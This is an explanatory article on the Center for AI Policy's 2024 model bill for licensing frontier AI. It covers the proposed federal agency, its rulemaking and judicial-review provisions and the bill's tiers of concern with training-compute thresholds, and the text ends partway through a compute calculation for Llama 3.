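# The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024: the Center for AI Policy's model bill for licensing frontier AI

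## What the act is and where it came from

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a proposed United States federal law that would require developers to get government permits for the most capable AI systems. It is model legislation, a complete draft statute that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt in whole or in part. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published it in April 2024, but no member of Congress ever introduced it. The bill would create a new federal agency, sort AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they might be, and require separate permits for the hardware, training, storage and release of systems in the upper tiers. It would also set up a register of specialised AI chips, expose developers to lawsuits and in some cases prison, and let the President halt AI work in an emergency.

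CAIP launched in 2023, the year before it published the bill, and registered its first lobbyist that December. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was the bill's public spokesman. In CAIP's press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", so a federal law has to provide for monitoring the most advanced systems and intervening quickly when something goes wrong.

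"This risk" covers only some of the concerns people have about AI. On the *Model Legislation* page for its 2025 rewrite of the bill, the Center for AI Policy called job loss, invasion of privacy and bias real problems, but said it specialised in risks that could kill millions of people or bring down civilisation. The 2024 act has the same focus. Its duties and powers depend on the term "major security risk", which covers large-scale dangers such as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI agents that operate beyond human control.

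### Frontier AI, compute and weights

Frontier AI means general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Definitions differ on whether a system must also be potentially dangerous to qualify. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reserve the term for highly capable general models that could threaten public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how a regulator might approve such models, applies it to any general model near the state of the art.

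Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the bill by section number in *RTFB* and quoted parts of its text. The bill requires permits for any system with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and for any system at or very near the frontier. CAIP's drafters included frontier systems on the ground that nobody yet fully understands the threats they pose. The agency would therefore not have to prove that a new frontier model is dangerous before requiring a permit for it.

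Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a regulator who wants to act before training needs a stand-in for capability. The usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total, C, from the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, D:

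C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 70 billion adjustable values and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or roughly 10^24 FLOP, to train. The act's first duties would begin at this threshold, at least initially. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training text before training starts, so it can calculate in advance whether a run will reach the threshold.

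Although compute is a convenient measure, Anderljung and colleagues suggested it only as an initial filter, because better data and algorithms can produce the same performance from fewer operations. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Certified Safe* puts the growth of training compute since 2017 at more than fourfold a year, and at that pace the largest training runs grow a hundredfold in a little over three years. A threshold that covers only frontier models in one Congress may cover fairly ordinary products in the next, and much of the argument over the act's tiers concerns this problem.

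Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored in files that people can copy. Anyone who has these files, whether stolen or downloaded from a developer who published them, can run the model on suitable hardware, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards. The act therefore requires a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern system, separate from the permit to train it.

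### Permission in advance and payment afterwards

A government can deal with a dangerous product in two main ways. One is liability, which lets companies sell what they like but makes them pay when someone gets hurt. The other is licensing, or what *Certified Safe* calls "approval regulation," which forbids the product until an official has looked at evidence that it is safe.

The report illustrates the move from one to the other with an example from American drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before federal inspectors had recovered the last of it. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies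 submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first had only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, in response to another drug disaster, thalidomide, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials.

The case for licensing is fairly simple for catastrophic risks. A court can order a company to pay for the damage it did, but the order does little good if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and none if society can't recover from the harm. Licensing is difficult, however, because officials must know what to require. A laboratory could have tested Elixir Sulfanilamide for poison in 1937, and one did so within weeks of the first deaths, but the equivalent test for AI is much less settled. *Certified Safe* favours approval regulation, yet it includes among the main obstacles the need to specify completely what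 a safe model must demonstrate and to devise reliable experiments for each requirement. CAIP's drafters put permits at the centre of the act and added liability for harm that occurs anyway.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Others proposed licensing AI developers before CAIP did. During 2023 the idea was close to being a respectable position in Washington, and some of the people who would have needed the licences supported it. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, as supporters of approval regulation. On 7 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law that called for an independent oversight body to license developers of advanced models. The framework outlined principles but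 contained no statutory language.

Anderljung and colleagues had made the fullest argument in the research literature two months earlier. Their paper had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it carries a note that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a deployed model, and models spread through theft or publication faster than safeguards can follow. They concluded that regulation needs safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply.

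Licensing was one option under the last of these. The paper discussed licences for deploying frontier models and "potentially" for developing them, and it warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. It also acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Turning these proposals into law still required thresholds, an application procedure, a body to hear appeals, and penalties. CAIP's bill supplies most of these but leaves some of the hardest standards for the new agency to set.

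### The Gladstone action plan

The proposal closest to the bill is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. It proposes a plan against two dangers, the use of advanced AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. The work took thirteen months and included consultations with more than two hundred people in government, industry and research. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the report's public release to 11 March 2024. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that the State Department paid for the work under a $250,000 contract. The department did not adopt the plan, and a disclaimer at the front states that the views in it are the authors' own.

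The plan has five "lines of effort". The first three deal with interim safeguards, government preparedness and safety research, the fourth with legislation, and the fifth with international agreements. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated the day the plan was released, the Center for AI Policy wrote that its model legislation "corresponds to Line of Effort 4", but that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan.

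Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to create a "Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA)" with power to make rules and issue licences. CAIP's bill would create an agency with the same name, except that "AI" is spelled out. Both documents also provide for civil and criminal liability and for emergency powers against fast-moving AI incidents. Gladstone also warned against burdening small developers, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted, and CAIP's bill addresses the same concern with a short fast-track application and fee exemptions. The agency names are too close for coincidence, but CAIP does not state on its page which group coined the name. It describes the two organisations as working "alongside" each other.

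Gladstone's proposals went further in substance. TIME reported that under its plan, Congress would outlaw training above a certain level of compute and require government permission above a lower level. The agency would set the ceiling, and Gladstone gave the example of a level just above what it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gladstone also wanted officials to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME he thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban, because existing policy used compute thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny and never to make a training run illegal.

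CAIP's bill sets no upper limit on the size of system a developer may apply for a permit to train, although the agency could set conditions for the most dangerous tier that nobody knows how to meet. The agency must weigh the risks and benefits of each open system and make no automatic decisions, so open weights are not banned outright. Mowshowitz doubted, however, that any high-concern model with published weights could meet the other criteria.

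The two also differ in timing. Harris and colleagues placed the new agency after one to three years of interim measures by the executive branch, and described the legislation as groundwork for a period four or more years away. CAIP offered Congress the fourth step, legislation, on its own, for immediate use. Gladstone's later work was closer to the bill. In a guide for Congress announced that June, Gladstone AI (2024) called for tiered licences for model developers, hardware providers and data centres, and for whistleblower protection, which CAIP had already drafted.

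### The release, and what became of it

CAIP's web page of 11 March already linked to the model legislation, which suggests that some version of the text was public four weeks before the official launch on 9 April 2024. CAIP launched the bill with a press release, a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. The new landing page, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), repeated most of the March wording but left out the references to Gladstone. On it, CAIP invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the bill and offered to help adapt it.

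The bill had no congressional sponsor. Green-Lowe counted about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill to discuss it and four briefings for congressional staff, Politico Pro reported that day. A fair number of offices had therefore heard of the proposal, but the figures don't show how many liked it.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote the act, and no senator sponsored it. A web page called *The Dawn of Regulation* wrongly describes it as a Senate bill by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters that is moving through the legislative process. The act is also easy to confuse with CAIP's later rewrite, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (RAIA), which has a similar name but different contents.

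### The sections in order

The numbering below follows Mowshowitz's commentary. He skipped the opening and called sections 18 to 20 boilerplate, so the entries for those parts come from the list in *The Dawn of Regulation*, which is more reliable about the bill's contents than about its sponsors. The draft's own numbering is inconsistent in at least one place. A clause in section 6 refers to emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but Mowshowitz lists section 11 as appeals. The drafters probably added sections and missed a cross-reference.

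| Section | Matter |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Title, purpose and a statement of Congress's concern about advanced AI |
| 3 | Definitions, including the tiers of concern |
| 4 | The new Administration, its head and its conflict-of-interest rules |
| 5–6 | Power to make rules, and how Congress and the courts may review them |
| 7 | Registration and monthly testing of medium-concern systems |
| 8 | Permits for high-concern systems: hardware, training, weights, deployment |
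| 9 | Further requirements for extremely high-concern systems |
| 10 | Decisions on applications by three-member panels of "AI Judges" |
| 11 | Appeals to a board and then to the courts |
| 12 | Tracking of high-performance AI hardware |
| 13 | Yearly report to Congress |
| 14 | Civil liability |
| 15 | Criminal penalties |
| 16 | Emergency powers |
| 17 | Protection of whistleblowers |
| 18–20 | Cooperation between agencies, precedence over conflicting state laws, funding |
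| 21 | Severability: what happens to the rest if a court strikes down a part |

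## The new federal administration and its power to make rules

Section 4 of the bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), which would write the act's rules and issue its permits. FAISA would have a single head, the Administrator, rather than several voting commissioners like the Federal Trade Commission. The President would appoint the Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. The Administrator's deputies would include a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who could formally contest decisions that seemed too lenient.

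The choice of Administrator would matter a great deal, because the bill leaves many of its standards for the agency to write. Jules Robins, who read the bill after Mowshowitz asked for volunteers, was delighted with most of it. His first complaint was that it relied heavily on top officials embracing its purpose.

### Who could work there

Federal ethics law already bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, but it often lets them keep those investments. Senior officials who leave government may not lobby their old agency for a year, or two years for the highest ranks. FAISA's rules would be stricter. According to Mowshowitz's account of section 4, the agency's senior staff could not own AI-related stock or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could take only "reasonable compensation".

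These rules address a real problem, since an official who expects a job at an AI company has a reason to go easy on it. But many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model work at the labs, or did until recently. A researcher who left a lab in 2024 could not have taken a senior post until 2027, when much of what they knew would be out of date. Mowshowitz also worried about revolving doors, but thought the rules might be too harsh. As he describes them, they cover only senior staff, so FAISA could still hire recent lab employees to do the technical work.

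The bill would let FAISA hire faster than an ordinary agency and pay up to 150% of base pay in many positions. In 2024 the top of the General Schedule, the government's standard pay scale, was about $160,000 before local adjustments. If that is the base, FAISA could have offered at most about $240,000, which is good pay in Washington but well below what senior researchers make at frontier labs. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules as the reasons government is uncompetitive with industry. CAIP's bill would ease the first two problems but make the divestment rules stricter.

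### Fees and fines

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the bill would fund FAISA from the fees and fines it collected, giving the agency a reason to impose them and weakening Congress's control over its budget. By contrast, ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suggested fees like the FDA's for the regulator it proposed, because an agency that depends on applicants' money has a reason to deal with them promptly.

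The Supreme Court rejected the constitutional objection to this kind of funding five weeks after CAIP launched the bill. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law", and lenders had argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) broke this rule by drawing its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (May 2024), the Court held by seven votes to two that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it. Justice Thomas noted that early Congresses had paid for the customs service and the Post Office partly out of the money each collected. A statute that let FAISA spend its permit fees on running the permit system would very likely pass this test.

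The ruling doesn't resolve Chilson's complaint about incentives. Due process can bar a judge from profiting from the fines he imposes, but the Court has been less strict about enforcement staff. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) it allowed a Labor Department office to recover its costs from child-labour penalties, partly because the office acted as a prosecutor and the penalties came to less than 1% of its budget. FAISA might depend on fines far more heavily. A simple remedy would be to let the agency keep its fees but require it to send the fines to the Treasury.

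Congress can still cut an agency's standing funding. In 2025 it lowered the ceiling on the CFPB's annual draw from 12% to 6.5% of a fixed measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. But it had to pass a law to do so, whereas an agency on yearly appropriations loses money if Congress does nothing.

The bill also leaves open whether fees would raise enough to fund the agency. It sets no amounts and exempts research, fast-track applications and open-source projects. Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Few companies train frontier models, and if ten of them had to support an agency costing $100 million a year, each would owe $10 million. The largest could easily pay that, but it might be too much for a newcomer.

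### Rules that skip the waiting period

Section 6 covers how FAISA makes rules and who can stop them. Mowshowitz at first relied on a summary from Gemini, Google's AI model, instead of reading the section. According to the summary, the section gave the Administrator unusual flexibility balanced by congressional review. He read the section himself after Chilson posted a passage from it as the worst thing in the bill.

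The passage begins with the Congressional Review Act (CRA). Hart-Curran (2026) explains in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* that this 1996 law lets Congress veto an agency's rule by a joint resolution that the President signs. Major rules, roughly those that cost the economy $100 million a year or more, normally take effect only after 60 days, to give Congress time to act. The President can waive this delay by executive order for a few reasons, including an emergency and national security.

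Clause (f)(1) would give the Administrator a version of this waiver. A rule could take effect without the wait if the Administrator told Congress in writing that avoiding delay was "necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk". Congress could still veto the rule afterwards. Chilson's article describes the bill as an attempt to exempt the Administrator from the CRA, which overstates what this clause does.

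The clause makes a modest change in practice. Agencies can already put a rule into force at once when they have "good cause" to skip public comment, as ACUS's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* notes. By itself, the clause also leaves in place the public comment process, which often takes a year or more, and the separate 30-day wait that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on agency procedure, imposes on most new rules. It would therefore save about a month at the end of a long procedure.

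Mowshowitz took reassurance from his belief that a court could review the finding of a major security risk, but he was probably wrong. The Congressional Research Service points out that the CRA bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission under" it, and the Administrator's finding would be a determination under the CRA. A company could still sue over the rule, but it probably couldn't restore the 60-day wait by arguing that there was no urgency. The clause would be valid because Congress wrote the CRA and can change it for one agency.

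### The 20% provision

Clause (f)(2) is much harder to defend. When Congress vetoes a rule under the CRA, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. This ban gives the veto most of its lasting force. Without it, Congress might have to veto much the same rule again a few months later, and each resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that overturn their own appointees' rules.

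It is unclear how different a new rule must be from one Congress has struck down. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Congressional Review Act (CRA) does not define "substantially the same," and in 2017 the Cato Institute's *Should We Fear Zombie Regulations* observed that courts had never authoritatively interpreted the phrase, since Congress had almost never used the law. Finkel and Sullivan (2011), in *A Cost-Benefit Interpretation of the "Substantially Similar" Hurdle*, proposed judging similarity by a rule's costs and benefits. Their example was the workplace ergonomics rule that Congress struck down in 2001, the only rule it overturned under the CRA in the law's first twenty years.

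Under the model bill, a new FAISA rule would not be "substantially the same" as one Congress had vetoed if it changed "at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20%". If Congress vetoed a rule that applied to systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, FAISA could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs grow by 20% in about seven weeks, so the new rule would soon cover nearly everything the old one did. FAISA could also reissue the rule with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^24, or keep the original threshold and reduce a $1 million fine to $800,000.

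The drafters justified this provision by saying that rules that look alike may differ greatly in a fast-moving technical field. That is sometimes true, but it is a reason to look at what a change does. Mowshowitz, who defended most of section 6, called the provision "shenanigans" and wanted it removed. He suggested requiring an agency to flag any rule that resembles a rejected one, so that Congress could send it back or change its mind.

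A court would probably still uphold the provision, because one Congress can qualify a ban that an earlier Congress enacted. The provision cites section 802(b)(2) of title 5, but the ban is in section 801(b)(2), as Notice & Comment's *A Preemptive Grin Without the Statutory Cat* shows. A judge would likely overlook the error. The provision also leaves a gap, because the CRA contains two bans, as bankregblog explains in *Substantially the Same*. An agency may not reissue the old rule "in substantially the same form", and it may not issue a new one that is "substantially the same". The bill defines only the second phrase, so a company could argue that a vetoed rule with one number changed was still the old rule in substantially the same form.

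A court might never hear it, because the CRA bars judicial review. The provision would then matter mainly in politics, because the Administrator could tell Congress that the statute expressly allowed the second attempt.

### The major-questions clause

Clause (g) names and responds to a line of Supreme Court cases on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on an old provision of the Clean Air Act to set limits that would have pushed the country's electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court held by six to three that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power.

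The bill states that Congress intends FAISA to reduce the major security risks of advanced general-purpose AI "using any and all of the methods described in this Act". It expressly authorises the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures and directs courts to interpret the act broadly. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post summarised the clause as Congress confirming that it meant to give away this much power.

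The clause is barely needed for the core of the act. In *West Virginia*, an agency had found a sweeping new power in old, vague statutory language. The act, by contrast, expressly bars anyone from training a high-concern system without a permit, which leaves little doubt that the new agency can require one.

The clause would matter more for powers the act does not clearly grant, but it is weaker there. If FAISA decided to regulate the electricity supply of data centres, "any and all of the methods described" would not cover it, because the act does not describe that method. A general instruction to read the law broadly would not add much. Congress put a similar instruction into the federal racketeering statute, and in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993) the Supreme Court said that this was no invitation to apply the law to purposes Congress never had. Listing a particular power in the act is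 the safest way to protect it.

A related objection is that Congress can't delegate so much legislative power at all. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2024) raised this in *Defining "Frontier AI"* about laws that let an agency define frontier AI. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a test they called lenient in practice, though some commentators expected the Supreme Court to tighten it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the fees that pay for rural and low-income telephone service, the Court instead kept the lenient test by six to three. FAISA's instruction to reduce major security risks, a term the act defines, would probably satisfy that test.

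### What a court would need to strike down a rule

Normally a court sets aside an agency's rule if it is arbitrary, if the agency skipped a required procedure, or if it goes beyond the statute. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, eleven weeks after the bill's launch, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

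*Loper Bright* only partly limits FAISA's power to interpret the bill, because the Court accepted that a statute can expressly give an agency the job of defining a term or filling in details. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within that grant and reasoned properly. The bill makes such a grant when it lets the Administrator update its technical definitions. But where the text is merely unclear, a court would give FAISA's reading no special weight. For example, a developer must apply for a new permit if it "substantially" changes a deployed model, and a judge would have the final say on what that word means unless the act gave FAISA the job of defining it.

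Under clause (i), by contrast, if FAISA makes a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter, a court may not weaken or set aside the new rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so will not pose major security risks or that the rule exceeded the Administrator's authority. This standard is considerably higher than the one in ordinary civil cases, where the party with the burden of proof has to show only that its version of the facts is more likely than not.

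The first route would be nearly impossible for a company to use, because it would have to prove that removing a precaution was safe when the drafters themselves believe that nobody fully understands the threats. If FAISA cut a threshold in half and gave no reasons, a court would strike down the rule under the APA, but under clause (i) the company would first have to show that the country was safe without the rule.

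The clause would probably fail on the second route, because whether a rule exceeds an agency's authority is a question of law, and standards of proof apply to questions of fact. Justice Breyer made that point about this same standard in a 2011 patent case, *Microsoft v. i4i*. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would most likely decide the legal question independently and then say that the standard had been met. Judges could go further and hold that an Administrator has no authority to make arbitrary rules, which would restore most of the usual review.

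Congress has considerable room to limit judicial review. During the Second World War it sent every challenge to federal price controls to one special court, with short deadlines and no power to suspend a regulation during a case. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). *Loper Bright* rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can change, but it also relied on judges' constitutional duty to say what the law is. A court that took that duty seriously would not enforce a rule it believed unlawful merely because the proof against it fell short of "clear and convincing".

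Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at the clause. He was surprised when Gemini thought courts would respect it. He ended up fairly relaxed about the clause because it covers only stricter definitions and criteria and leaves two grounds for review. A judge's reaction would probably fall between these two predictions, acknowledging the wording but reaching much the same result as without it, at least where the agency has plainly overstepped.

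### The ratchet

Clause (i) protects only rules that become stricter. Chilson's article describes a companion provision, a "one-way ratchet" under which the Administrator could update rules freely but would find it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. Ordinary administrative law applies the same standard to tightening and loosening rules. An agency must give good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it must to make one, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that it need not prove the new policy better than the old.

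Congress can lawfully restrict an agency from loosening its rules, though it rarely does. The federal law on appliance efficiency forbids the Energy Department to relax a standard it has set, and in 2004 a federal appeals court used that ban to stop the department from weakening its standard for air conditioners. CAIP's bill, as Chilson describes it, only makes loosening difficult, so it should survive a legal challenge more easily.

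A ratchet may suit AI less well than it suits air conditioners, whose efficiency gains last. A compute threshold dates quickly, and raising it to keep up loosens the rule. The ratchet may be meant to stop the agency from relaxing its rules too much under industry pressure, which has happened elsewhere. But an agency that can't easily drop pointless rules will use its limited staff to enforce them, and will hesitate to make a precautionary rule that it may be unable to undo.

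### The severability clause

Section 21, the bill's severability clause, keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part, except where this would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. Most severability clauses are a single sentence saying that the rest of the law survives, but this one also declares that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If striking down a part would leave the act ineffective, courts "should amend that portion" instead, to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits.

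Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic of the bill, read this as a claim that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". That reading is unfair, because the text makes the Constitution the limit on any amendment. Mowshowitz also disliked the clause when he first read it, but then decided that it was good law. His example was the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Affordable Care Act, which upheld the penalty for not buying health insurance because it could count as a tax. Mowshowitz argued that if the Court had decided otherwise, judges could sensibly have turned the penalty into a proper tax, with Congress's advance permission, and let Congress change the result if it objected.

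But writing statutes is Congress's job, and judges can't take it over even if Congress asks them to. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), litigants suggested ways to repair a faulty oversight board, and Chief Justice Roberts replied that such "editorial freedom" belongs to the legislature. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to rewrite an internet indecency law to save it, even though the statute had a severability clause.

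Courts sometimes come close to amending a statute. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges had too much unsupervised power, and it fixed the problem by letting the director of the patent office review their decisions, which the statute had not allowed. In the Affordable Care Act case, it stopped the government from using one penalty against states that refused to expand Medicaid and left the rest of the programme alone. In both cases, the Court disregarded words or limited their application but added none of its own. A judge could follow section 21 only to that extent.

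The middle provision has received less attention but could cause more trouble. Courts usually ask whether Congress would have wanted the rest of a law without the missing part. Section 21 would have them ask whether the rest reduces major security risks. If a court struck down the permits for model weights, for instance, it would have to decide whether the training permits still did more good than harm. Judges are badly placed to make that kind of forecast about technology and national security, so they would probably presume that the rest of the law was useful and leave it standing. An ordinary one-sentence clause would have achieved the same result.

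### How accountable the agency would be

Chilson considered the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had seen in his policy career, and FAISA "a democratically unaccountable government jobs program for doomers". He saw section 6 as a six-paragraph attempt to get around every possible check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz accepted the criticism of the 20% provision and disliked the sound of several others, but defended the general design. He argued that Congress will not keep up with AI, so someone has to be able to act until it passes a new law. He still wanted the statute to give the agency more guidance, and he wanted more democratic oversight of the agency.

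Each provision has a rationale, but Chilson is right that they all favour the agency. Together they leave a company or a hostile Congress less room than usual to challenge it. He goes too far, though, in saying that the section gets around any check. Congress keeps its veto and can repeal or amend the act, and courts can still decide whether a rule exceeds the agency's authority. He also overlooks the President's power to dismiss the head of an agency, the check that has grown most in recent years.

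Neither Chilson nor Mowshowitz mentions any rule about removing the Administrator, and such a rule would have little effect. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect the single head of an agency with significant executive power from dismissal. It struck out the protection for the CFPB's director and left the rest of the bureau running. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same principle to the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Later cases concerned members of commissions, whom *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had allowed Congress to protect. In May 2025 the Court let President Trump keep two dismissed members of such bodies out of office while their cases continued, and in December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. *Seila Law* already settles the matter for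 the Administrator because FAISA has a single head.

A new President could therefore dismiss the Administrator on the first day and, once the Senate agreed, install someone with opposite views. This answers part of Chilson's charge, since voters would have a say over the agency through the presidency. But the ratchet would also bind the new Administrator, so the rules could change only slowly. Supporters of the bill have reason to worry too, because the ratchet would not stop the agency from enforcing its rules half-heartedly. A President who wanted faster AI development could appoint someone who approved nearly every application, which is Robins's complaint again.

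### A new agency or an existing one

Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance experienced in getting political work done quietly on causes other than AI to read the bill without preparation. The acquaintance broadly approved of it, finding it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but made the most practical objection, which was that setting up a new agency would be a serious mistake. An existing agency would already have the managers, enforcement staff and systems that FAISA would have to build. Mowshowitz considered the question open because he thought a new body might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture.

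Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later without a director. Senators who wanted a weaker bureau blocked the nominee, and the Senate did not confirm anyone until July 2013. Some of the bureau's powers over companies other than banks could not begin until it had a director. FAISA would have the same weakness because its powers would rest on a single official whom the Senate must approve. AI develops so quickly that a similar three-year delay would be very long.

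On the other hand, any existing agency would have needed a new law and a lot of new staff to do the job. In the spring of 2024 the obvious candidate was the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which was a few months old, had a budget of up to $10 million for the year and had no power to regulate. The department also enforces export controls on advanced chips, which would help with the hardware register. Other departments hold scattered powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) surveyed them and estimated how likely the government was to use each one. Despite these powers, a U.S. Senate bill introduced that year, which would have put an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, warned that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

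ControlAI advised against placing an AI regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The drawback of the Commerce Department is that its main job is to help American industry grow. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because people had stopped trusting it to do both.

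Drafts from 2026 place the work in the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a plan to give the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) $100 million a year and the authority to charge fees and pay staff above the General Schedule. An office inside Commerce could therefore have good pay and fee income, which removes part of Mowshowitz's case for a separate agency.

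An existing department can also neglect a new office. The FRONTIER Act assigns its duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists this official's duties, which include setting minimum standards for developers' safety plans, licensing independent evaluators, revising the law's thresholds and running a confidential channel for incident reports. It criticises the bill for making so little provision for an office to carry them out.

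The acquaintance was probably right about the first few years, because the Commerce Department already has lawyers, investigators and a payroll system and could start work while FAISA was still waiting for an Administrator. The case for a separate agency gets stronger later, when the regulator has to refuse a permit to a company that the rest of the department is trying to help. Congress could get both advantages by starting the office inside Commerce, with its own budget and hiring powers, and setting a date for it to become independent.

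## The four tiers of concern and the duties of each

The act sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern, which determine what developers must do. The table follows Mowshowitz's account, which quotes the definitions of the lower three tiers and summarises the fourth.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
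| Medium concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test monthly, stop and report at 80% on a listed benchmark |
| High concern (Tier 3) | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
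| Extremely high concern | The agency writes the definition within 12 months | Deployment requirements, which the agency writes within 30 months |

The definitions of low and medium concern each combine a description of the danger with a specific number of operations. The agency can replace these numbers later, but until then they determine the tier.

A system's capabilities can place it in one tier and its training compute in another. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may need far less computing than a chatbot to become useful for designing a pathogen. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI therefore set two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The act has a single threshold of 10^24, and its low-concern definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, makes no exception for a small system with a dangerous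 capability. The medium-concern definition does exclude systems that qualify for a higher tier. A court could read the same exception into the low tier, because the high-concern definition covers any system with a dangerous capability, but an explicit exception would have avoided the dispute.

### From compute to capability

Nine days after CAIP launched the bill, Meta released two Llama 3 models, one with 8 billion adjustable values and one with 70 billion. It had trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

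6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

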